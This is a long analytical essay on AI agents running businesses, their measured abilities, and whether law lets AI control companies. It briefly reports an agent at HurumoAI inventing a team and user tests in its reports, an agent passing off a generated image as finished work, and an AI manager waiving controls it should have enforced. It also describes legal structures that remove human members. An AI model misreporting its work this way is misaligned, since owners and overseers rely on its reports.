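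### The dismissal and the labour law

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a sequence of events in which Luna played a smaller part than the headlines suggest.

Luna had written a staff handbook six days before it hired the employee. TechFeed, summarising The Decoder, reports that under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would lead to dismissal. The employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. Luna, which had forgotten its own policy, recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

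Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation. The case also involved snacks charged to the company card and absences from the sales floor, so a human manager might well have made the same decision. Petersson thinks a human would have made it much sooner.

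Humans noticed the problem, prompted the decision and carried it out. Luna made the decision, but it is unclear how freely, because its operator had pointed it to the rule and asked whether the employee should stay. In a company with no humans in charge, nobody would have asked that question. This case suggests the company would have kept paying someone who rarely arrived on time, which would be unfair to colleagues who had to cover the shifts.

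Forgetting rules is more serious when the law imposes them. Etailment reports, citing Der Spiegel, that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched out for it. The report does not specify the breaches. Employees can protect themselves this way only if they know their rights and can complain to a human. Those at Andon Market have humans to complain to because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the wages.

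Petersson welcomes Luna's kindness to its staff but has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. In the later Vending-Bench results, the most profitable model never lied, which makes the trade-off between kindness and profit less certain.

### The café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, shortly after the San Francisco shop opened, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an AI agent based on Google's Gemini. The café's budget was about $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Mona also created the menu and hired two people after phone interviews. The baristas make and serve the coffee and take Mona's instructions over Slack.

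Mona was better at setting up the café than at running it. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a business with a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an order for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

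Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited amount of text the model can process at once. When a past order drops out of that text, Mona can no longer take it into account. Luna's forgotten handbook and the repeated rewrites of one strategy document in the simulated games look like the same weakness. An ordinary stock-control program would prevent the duplicate orders but not the mistake with the eggs, where Mona failed to connect what it was buying with the kitchen it was buying for.

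By early May the café had taken in $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained most of the spending, and a café's first month is expensive, but sales did not pick up. In November 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's AI fees matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

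The café took in around $200 a day or more in its opening weeks, so ten customers would each have to spend over $20 to match that. Many of the early visitors probably came out of curiosity. At such a level of sales, the money left in May could hardly have covered six more months of rent, wages and supplies. An independent business would likely have closed, so Andon Labs has presumably been paying for the café in some other way.

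### A start-up staffed by agents, and a planned takeover

In 2025, the American journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which AI agents served as chief executive and chief technology officer and held every other job except his own. He wrote in Wired that November that the agents had email, Slack and phone numbers, and that each kept its memories in a document. Ratliff set the direction and had to prompt the agents to act, and a Stanford student helped him with the software.

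Within about three months, the agents had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, a web application that wastes time on the internet for the user and then sends a summary. Having a prototype did not mean the company was profitable, and the agents' reports on their own work were unreliable. The technology chief once phoned Ratliff to report on a development team and user testing that did not exist. Because the agents stored what they had said as memories, false claims could become part of the company's record.

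The agents also had trouble stopping. When Ratliff joked about holding a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the $30 of credit he had bought to run them. In a shop, someone can check an agent's account against the till and the shelves, but the owner of a software company staffed by agents may depend on their reports for nearly everything.

Skyfall AI, another start-up, plans to buy an existing company and give it an AI chief executive. This could be a more informative test than Andon Market or the café, which were new businesses with no earlier results for comparison. An established company has customers, trained staff and several years of accounts, so an observer could compare its profits before and after the change.

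It could also mislead, because experienced employees can keep a sound business going for a while under a poor chief executive. A fair test would have to run long enough for contracts to come up for renewal and for the AI to make a few large decisions. It would also need a record of every time the new owner overruled the AI. So far, Skyfall AI's plan is evidence only of what the company hopes to do.

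### The people behind the experiments

The organisers of these trials chose the businesses, the budgets and most of the published anecdotes, and they gain from the attention. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the start-up behind it. The founders told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they use the shop to find out what Luna can't handle and to improve their tests of AI systems. Both accounts can be true, because amusing failures attract publicity and also show what Luna can't handle.

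Andon Labs has also had a product to sell since September 2026, when it opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses. It described Pion as an agent designed to run any company fully autonomously, but its own shop was losing money at the time. The company has published many embarrassing failures, which counts in its favour, but outsiders such as the SFGATE reporter can check only what they can see in the shop.

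Andon Labs holds the leases and employs the staff in both cities, and it can replace the model whenever it likes. Petersson told KTVU that the company would do so as better models appeared. This may already have happened at Andon Market, since Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna and TechFeed names Opus 4.8. Andon Labs also decides whether to keep the businesses open, which is the most important decision given their accounts.

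## How close is a company that needs no human decision-maker?

Andon Labs' shop and café look roughly like the self-driving subsidiaries that Armour and Eidenmüller expected to come first. In 2019, the two lawyers did not think the AI of the time would replace top executives.

They were right about 2019, and the trials since then, with their losses and human helpers, don't overturn that judgement. But their reason for it holds up less well now. Most business AI at the time learned from large sets of labelled examples. It could learn which sales leads to follow, because companies face that question every day, but not whether to buy a particular competitor, because a company rarely faces that question and the answer depends on its own circumstances. They concluded that most decisions at the top would never supply enough data.

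Language models can attempt such questions without many earlier cases. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps which parks and water projects local governments are planning, before the work goes out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, then wrote a marketing plan and set prices. The software of 2019 could not have attempted this kind of strategy work. No plan can establish whether enough sales reps will pay for the service.

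The forecast that narrow subsidiaries would come first has held up better, although Andon Labs started with shops rather than the robotaxis or loan pools that Armour and Eidenmüller had in mind. They also pictured software that would beat people at a few kinds of decision and be useless at the rest. Andon Labs uses general-purpose models that can attempt nearly any decision but make many of them badly.

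### How long a task can an agent finish?

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and times them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

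A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about fourteen and a half hours but an 80% horizon of about one hour. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the next month, but the mistake was much too small to explain the gap. Even 80% is too low a standard for running a company, since a shop manager who got one order in five wrong would not keep the job. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

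The 50% measure has also reached its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the newest models may be well above that. But 16 hours is two working days, and a company's budget or lease runs for much longer.

### Office and freelance work

METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, while the Remote Labor Index covers far more of what a company might sell. It consists of 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Agents get the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with that of the professional who did the job, and the majority decides whether it is at least as good. Scale Labs, which helped develop the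 index, reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators.

Scores have risen quickly. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects (Jones, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, 2025). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3% (Welingelichte Kringen, *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, 2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, about half that.

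*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The agents still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. An agent that can complete long programming tasks therefore may not be able to handle a company's other work.

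Results look weaker when an employer applies its own standards. Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs someone to find and fill in the rest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch then tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met its standard for an employee.

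Routine business processes also remain difficult for AI models. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 41.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, which tests how well models automate such processes.

### What a task score leaves out

In all these tests, somebody has already decided what is worth doing. METR gives this as one reason why an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not take over every eight-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and suit a newcomer who knows nothing about the organisation. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) raises the same objection to tests of office work. Brand and Burnham expect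 AI with higher scores to be more useful, but they say even a very high score would not imply that AI could do the whole of a profession.

A chief executive has to work without a brief, since a goal like "make this profitable" leaves open what to sell, to whom and how much to risk. When OpenAI tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in its 2025 GDPval benchmark, the best model came close to human experts. But according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, models appeared weaker in occupations that involve building relationships, working out what a client really wants, or making judgement calls that data cannot settle. This problem may not disappear as models get smarter. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted.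 That is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback he has seen is also negative.

Feedback is also much slower in a company. A client can reject a bad logo the same afternoon. Andon Market's founders signed a three-year lease, and if the shop is still losing money in its second year, the cause could be the location, the prices, the stock or the manager. An agent that makes a decision like that lease only once every few years gets little chance to learn from it.

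Competitors also react to what a company does, whereas a freelance project stays the same while an agent works on it. A sensible price may be wrong a day later because a rival has responded to it. In the simulated vending games, one agent wiped out another's water sales overnight by undercutting its price by one cent.

### A hundred decisions in a row

If an agent gets each decision right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of getting 100 decisions in a row right (0.99^100). Luna, the agent at Andon Market, makes dozens of decisions a day, so it would reach 100 within days. At 99.9% accuracy per decision, the chance of getting 100 in a row right rises to about 90%, but for 1,000 in a row it is about 37%.

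In practice, an agent's errors tend to cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An owner can benefit from this by limiting the company to decisions that the agent reliably gets right, which is another reason to start with a narrow business. But asking the agent to try again often won't help, since it will fail in the same way.

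Newer models have not solved this. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts at 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis. If the questions were equally hard and the errors independent, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%. If some questions were harder than others, its average accuracy would be lower, but not below 62.5%.

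However, the 37% figure applies only if any single error would end the company, and most would not. Human managers make mistakes every week, and their companies survive because someone notices and fixes the errors, for example by sending back a duplicate order. If a check catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, an agent that is right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 decisions without an unrepaired error. Making the agent err one-tenth as often would improve the result by the same amount. If the check catches only half of the errors, the chance is about 61%.

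The size of the errors matters too. A café can survive a bad bread order every week, but one illegal contract or one payment to a fraudster may put it out of business. A sensible owner would check large and irreversible decisions much more carefully than small ones.

Much therefore depends on whether AI can check AI. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrate their own work, and that results improve when a separate agent criticises each draft. But the automated judge it built to replace its human evaluators was far too lenient with new models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.33%. The researchers had tuned the judge on older models, where it closely matched the human scores.

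They attribute this to the difficulty of checking the work. A judge has to open the files in professional software and examine them as a client would, which current agents do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. A judge cannot catch this without opening the 3D file. The AI chief executive of Anthropic's office shop similarly approved most of the lenient treatment it was supposed to prevent.

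For now, people do much of the work of correcting AI output. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found in a September survey that 36.6% of digital freelancers had been asked to fix or finish work produced by AI. Jones cites a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching platform BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, in which 40% had received low-quality AI work in the previous month that they or a colleague then had to redo. AI has clearly spread through ordinary workplaces, but those workplaces have people who can correct its output.

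A freelance studio run entirely by Fable 5.2 would have no such person. At the model's present score, about 41% of the studio's projects would be good enough, and the model would have to identify which ones. If the studio delivered everything, most of its clients would get work below a professional's standard.

### What still needs a person

Even a very reliable AI would need people for some things. Better models would remove some of these needs, but others come from law or from what outsiders are willing to trust.

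| Function | Why a person is needed now | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a bank account | Banks generally have to establish which people own or control a company | Law |
| Proving identity | Passports and similar documents identify human beings | Law |
| Signing for regulated duties | In the United States, for example, the top executives of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports | Law |
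| Raising capital | Investors and lenders want to know whom they are backing and whom they can pursue | Trust |
| Physical work | Somebody has to stock the shelves, clean the car and make the coffee | Ability |
| Interpreting vague goals and catching errors | Agents still do both unreliably | Ability |

Physical work may be the least important obstacle in the table, because it requires human workers but not a human manager. Luna, for example, found and paid painters. Robots may eventually do some of this work, but a company that can hire people doesn't have to wait for them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims substantial progress on robotics tests and three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch.

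The legal requirements don't guarantee that a person makes the decisions either. A bank may ask for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The owner of a robotaxi company could pass that check and then leave every decision to the software. An executive can also sign AI-prepared accounts without reading them closely, but then risks the penalties.

A human signature helps less with raising capital, because investors can refuse for any reason. An AI-run subsidiary avoids this problem if its parent supplies the money, as Andon Labs does. An independent company would have to persuade outside investors, probably with several years of accounts, and no AI-run business described so far has accounts that would help.

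### Would competition remove the human anyway?

Armour and Eidenmüller expect competition to force human managers out once algorithms do the job better. They don't expect companies to adopt other scholars' proposal to hand the board's work to specialist firms staffed by people.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a prediction similar to Jones's. He expects people and AI working together to outperform either alone until using AI alone becomes more efficient, as happened in chess.

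The comparison with chess supports only part of this. A human partner became useless to a chess program because the human could contribute only moves, and the program's moves were better. A company director also gives shareholders someone to dismiss and a lender someone to hold to a promise, which is useful even if the director's decisions are slightly worse than the software's.

The incentive to remove human decision-makers also depends on what they cost. A large company saves very little by getting rid of ten directors. The owner of 500 robotaxi companies would save a lot, because 500 boards that did their job properly could easily cost more than the cars earn. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest in very small companies. In large ones, speed would be the stronger pressure, since a committee that meets once a month cannot match a rival that reconsiders its prices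 every hour. But the committee can hand pricing over to software and keep the decisions that can wait a month.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already putting pressure on prices for individual tasks. In the PYMNTS survey, 28.7% of digital freelancers had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Yet 45% had more work than a year earlier, and only 15% had less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients gave AI-related projects larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and findings about freelancers may not apply to company directors. Still, cheaper AI has so far changed what clients ask freelancers to do more than it has replaced freelancers.

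Those who deal with a company may also reward it for keeping a human in charge. A bank might charge less interest if the owner personally guarantees the loan, and a hospital might prefer a supplier whose manager it can phone when a delivery fails. If the lower interest or extra business is worth more than the manager's salary, competition will favour the company that keeps the manager.

This works only for people who can bargain. A pedestrian injured by a robotaxi never had a chance to bargain for a human director. It also assumes that a human is the cheapest way to provide accountability. A lender might prefer a parent company's guarantee, a cash deposit or an insurance policy to a director with modest savings. Where such substitutes are cheap, companies have little commercial reason to keep people in charge.

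### Which companies could go first, and when?

The best early candidates are companies that make small, reversible decisions, find out quickly whether they were right, and need few signatures or deliveries, such as a subsidiary that sells digital products. According to Welingelichte Kringen, agents do best on the Remote Labor Index at audio, images such as logos and advertisements, written reports, and finding and organising data. Mollick's service for sales reps combines the last two. Projects with many files that have to fit together, such as a house design that must be correct from every angle, remain much harder.

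A company that holds a pool of loans could also plausibly run without a human decision-maker, because its contracts settle most questions in advance, though its investors would probably insist on keeping a human involved, given the sums at stake. The robotaxi company looks less promising than it did in 2019. Dispatching and billing are easy to automate, but the car needs cleaning, repairs and permits, and one mistake can injure someone.

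Forecasts of AI progress in general differ widely. Armour and Eidenmüller cited a 2018 survey in which leading AI scientists put human-level AI anywhere from a decade to two centuries away. An early-2026 forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, gives a median of three years, even though it forecasts slower progress on METR's measure in 2026 or 2027. Hong and colleagues report that in February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own job and the AI failed every task. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

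The Center for AI Safety suggested a shorter timeline in November 2026, when it said that scores on the Remote Labor Index were doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That rate is about right for the first year, but another doubling would bring the record to about 83% by February 2027, after which it could not double again. The index also leaves out months-long projects and conversations with clients, which are a large part of running a company.

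*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many kinds of work at once, and that sudden jumps on a narrow set of tasks were rare. If management follows the same pattern, companies will hand over one type of decision after another, and it may be hard to say exactly when the last human stopped making decisions.

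On this evidence, a parent company could probably set up a small digital subsidiary with no human decision-maker within a year or two, if it were willing to cover the losses. An independent company that covers its own costs and raises its own money seems much further away. It would need agents that notice their own expensive mistakes, and the automated judge's scores suggest that agents' ability to do this lags behind their ability to do the work.

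## Can an AI lawfully control a company today?

A business can have a subsidiary with no human decision-maker only if the law allows it, however good the AI is. Software has no legal standing of its own. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, finds that no court or country has recognised an AI as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but never published documents to support the claim.

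A company is already a legal person, so an AI that controls it doesn't need to be a legal person too. The AI can have control *in law* if the company's own rules make its output the company's decision. If a human holds the office and signs whatever the AI recommends, the AI can have control only *in fact*, and it loses that control as soon as the human refuses to sign.

### An LLC with no members

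The best-developed argument for control in law concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US form. Its owners, called members, write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that those rules can put software in charge. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

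1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that runs the software and any intellectual property rights in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

An ordinary operating agreement can already oblige an LLC to buy something whenever its price falls below a set figure. Bayern argues that an agreement can likewise oblige the LLC to act on any algorithm's output that a court could verify. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 comparison of US, German, Swiss and British law by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, calls this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle".

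Under US agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, according to an influential summary cited in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016). Here the user is the LLC, so if the software orders tyres for a robotaxi, the LLC owes the garage the money, just as it would if a human manager had placed the order.

The software doesn't have to be intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is an online storage service that takes payment, rents space from providers such as Amazon and retrieves customers' files. It would need a way to respond to lawsuits, because a company that never answers one can lose by default. The founder could hire a lawyer in advance, with authority only to defend the LLC.

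Transferring the software to an LLC is harder with today's AI agents than with the programs Bayern had in mind. Luna and Mona, the agents that manage Andon Labs' shop and café, run on models that belong to Anthropic and Google. A founder can't give an LLC a model that belongs to somebody else. The LLC would own only an account, and the provider could replace the model or close the account. A model that anyone can download and run would avoid this problem, but the LLC would have to keep its own computers running.

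### Does an LLC need a member?

Lawyers have raised two main objections to this structure. One is that an agreement to follow whatever the software outputs may be too indefinite to enforce, a concern Bayern draws from the work of his colleague Lauren Scholz. He replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that a founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary. His reply probably applies to language models too, even though their answers are hard to predict, because a court would only have to establish from the records which answer the model gave.

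The more serious objection is to the founder's withdrawal. Matthew Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. According to Bayern, Scherer's argument rests largely on definitions. For example, New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company stops being an LLC when the last person leaves.

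Bayern points out that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a later section sets out when an LLC survives the loss of its last member. Virginia's statute allows an LLC to have no members when it is formed, and so does the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law on which many states base their own. The model law's drafters wanted to permit "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance and keep until a client needs one. Bayern concedes that a shelf company does no business while it waits, but the existence of such companies makes it hard to argue that an LLC without members is a contradiction in terms.

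Time limits look like a bigger obstacle, because under the uniform act an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that this limit is only a default. The act lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement may not change, and this one isn't on the list. New York's limit is 180 days, and its statute expressly lets the operating agreement set a different period.

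Bayern seems to have the better argument about the wording of the rules, but their purpose helps him less. The rules exist largely to cover a temporary gap, such as the time a dead owner's heirs need to decide what to do. Bayern and colleagues acknowledge that their structure would prolong indefinitely a situation that lawmakers meant to be temporary. A judge who cares about purpose could accept their whole reading of the text and still refuse to allow that.

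Scherer also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern responds with a story about a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. The seller has already received the full price and the neighbours have lost nothing, so it is unclear what a court would achieve by dissolving the LLC. Even after dissolution, the LLC would continue to exist while somebody paid its debts and sold its assets, which can take years.

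This example may make the case look too easy, because nobody in it is harmed. An unpaid creditor would be a much more sympathetic plaintiff than a curious neighbour. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warns that criminals would exploit legal entities controlled by an algorithm, which he calls "algorithmic entities". Bayern responds to such worries by arguing that the law should deal with the abuse itself, as it does when people misuse ordinary LLCs. States would also keep some power over the company, since the uniform act doesn't let an operating agreement remove the rules on dissolution by a court or the state.

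### Two LLCs that own each other

Bayern has a second structure that avoids the argument about missing members. The founder registers two LLCs and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software. Each LLC then becomes a member of the other. When the founder withdraws from both, each still has one member, so the 90-day limit never starts.

Corporate law has long restricted similar arrangements. In Delaware, a corporation's shares carry no votes while a company it controls holds them, because the board could otherwise use those votes to keep itself in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Even if one did, the software would keep control, because everything is already set in the operating agreements and neither LLC needs to vote.

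Founders could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and paid a small sum to join. Any change requires 990 votes, and the founder pays 20 members to promise to vote no, so a proposal can never get more than 980. A more realistic version has four people who support the project, agree that overriding the software requires a unanimous vote, and sign contracts not to interfere.

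Keeping the founder as the sole member would be simpler, but it would give the software much weaker control. A sole member can ordinarily take the profits and rewrite the operating agreement at any time, so the software would control the company only for as long as the founder wanted. The same was true of the algorithm Vital and its veto at a Hong Kong fund.

No US court appears to have ruled on an LLC set up using either of Bayern's methods. He expects the question to arise only after such a company has been doing business for some time, because nobody has to announce that the founder has left. Operating agreements are private, and a dishonest founder could register a false member.

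One state with favourable law would be enough for the structure to spread. US courts generally decide questions about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed, so a founder living in a state with unfavourable law could register the LLC in a favourable one.

### Who has to be human on the board?

US law gives an AI less room to manage a corporation than to manage an LLC. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, observes that a corporation's managers must be natural persons (human beings), whereas another company can manage a firm that isn't a corporation. Rhee would let AI act as a manager, but only in private firms that aren't corporations.

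Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, but it lets a corporation's charter give some or all of the board's powers to other persons. An LLC counts as a person for this purpose, though an AI does not. In theory, a charter could therefore give the power to set prices or open new branches to an LLC whose operating agreement leaves those decisions to software, while the human directors kept the board's other powers. This arrangement is untested, and a court would want to know who owed the duty of oversight for the decisions the board had given up.

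The Cayman Islands don't generally require a company's directors to be human, so another company can serve as director. An AI would still have to act through a company, because software can't be a director in its own name.

In the United Kingdom, every company must have at least one human director, but its other directors may be companies. An AI therefore couldn't fill every seat on a board, but it might still control the board. If a company had one human director and two directors that were AI-run LLCs, the LLCs could outvote the human on any decision made by majority. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015 that would close this route, but it had not taken effect when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017.

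Britain's limited liability partnership (LLP) is more flexible. It needs two members but no board, and both members can be companies. The members could agree that the LLP will act on the software's output, and then take no part in its daily business apart from duties such as signing the accounts.

In theory, the two members could both leave. A member who lets an LLP run for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but if both leave at the same moment, nobody is left to be liable. Bayern and colleagues don't expect an LLP without members to last. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and without members to sign its accounts, it could eventually be struck off the register.

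Germany requires a GmbH, its main form of private limited company, to have human managing directors. German lawyers have debated since 1915 what happens when a GmbH loses its last shareholder, and most now think it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One argument against letting it exist permanently without shareholders is that it would have nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues note that an AI could make those decisions, but the company would still need its human managing director.

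The table separates what an AI could control legally from what it could control only in practice, with a human signing. Entries that mention an AI-run company, such as Bayern's LLC, assume that some jurisdiction accepts one.

| Form | Who must be human? | Control in law | Control only in fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US LLC | Nobody, if Bayern is right | Everything the operating agreement gives the software | Anything a remaining member can take back |
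| Delaware corporation | Every director | Powers the charter gives to an AI-run company | The board's other decisions |
| Cayman Islands company | No director | Decisions of a director that is an AI-run company | Decisions of any human directors |
| UK company | At least one director | Votes of additional directors that are AI-run companies | Decisions of the human director |
| UK LLP | No member | Business that the members' agreement gives to software | Tasks reserved for members, such as signing accounts |
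| German GmbH | Every managing director | None of the managing directors' decisions | All of their decisions |

If even one US state accepted an LLC with no humans in it, that LLC could become a director of a Cayman Islands company or a member of a British LLP, roles that software cannot hold itself.

An AI can control a company in practice without such a structure, as long as a human is willing to sign for it. Under Swiss law, the risk of liability might make that person hesitate. A Swiss corporation's directors can delegate management, and if they do so properly, they are liable only for how they choose, instruct and monitor the managers. Bayern and colleagues think courts might not extend this protection to a director who delegates to software. The director would then be liable for the AI's decisions as if they were the director's own. A shareholder could promise to cover any claims, which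 would make the job easier to fill but would also give the director less reason to read what the software proposes.

### Laws for companies run by code

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several US states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code. The best-known of these laws concern decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO's members typically hold digital tokens and vote through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreed steps automatically.

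A 2021 Wyoming law lets a DAO register as an LLC. The original version let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" DAO, run by its smart contract, as long as somebody could still update the code. A 2022 amendment appears to have narrowed this option by giving management to the members, or to the members and their smart contracts together. A DAO with no human involvement fits the amended wording poorly.

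Legislators also wrote these laws for smart contracts, which apply fixed rules that members can read before they join, such as "pay the supplier if 60% vote yes". An AI agent instead decides case by case which supplier to use. A DAO could write a smart contract that pays whomever an AI model selects, but its members would know much less about what they had agreed to.

Argentina has proposed something closer to a fully self-driving corporation. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill for a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would run and which could exist without human shareholders. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that the bill would replace company law in force since 1972. President Javier Milei has argued that such companies need limited liability because their AI systems would exercise independent judgement in unpredictable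 conditions.

The bill would still keep several humans involved. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous version, modelled on a DAO, needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. Anyone who configures or supervises the AI as a director remains responsible for what the AI does.

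The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that the plan would remove the clearly accountable human from a company's decisions. Milei replies that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because the authorities would have a named entity to deal with. His office, the Presidencia de la Nación, adds that legal personality gives an organisation its own assets and brings its legal relationships into one place. That helps a creditor only if the company has enough assets to pay. The bill was still before Congress in early July.

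### Laws against AI personhood

Some US states have instead passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022. Under it, AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2024, Utah barred its courts, agencies, local governments and legislature from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban covers the rights and obligations of companies as well as those of human beings, so Utah could not give an AI even the limited legal status of a company.

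Animal rights campaigners challenged the Utah law in January 2025. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 because it was not one the court could decide, which left open whether the law is constitutional.

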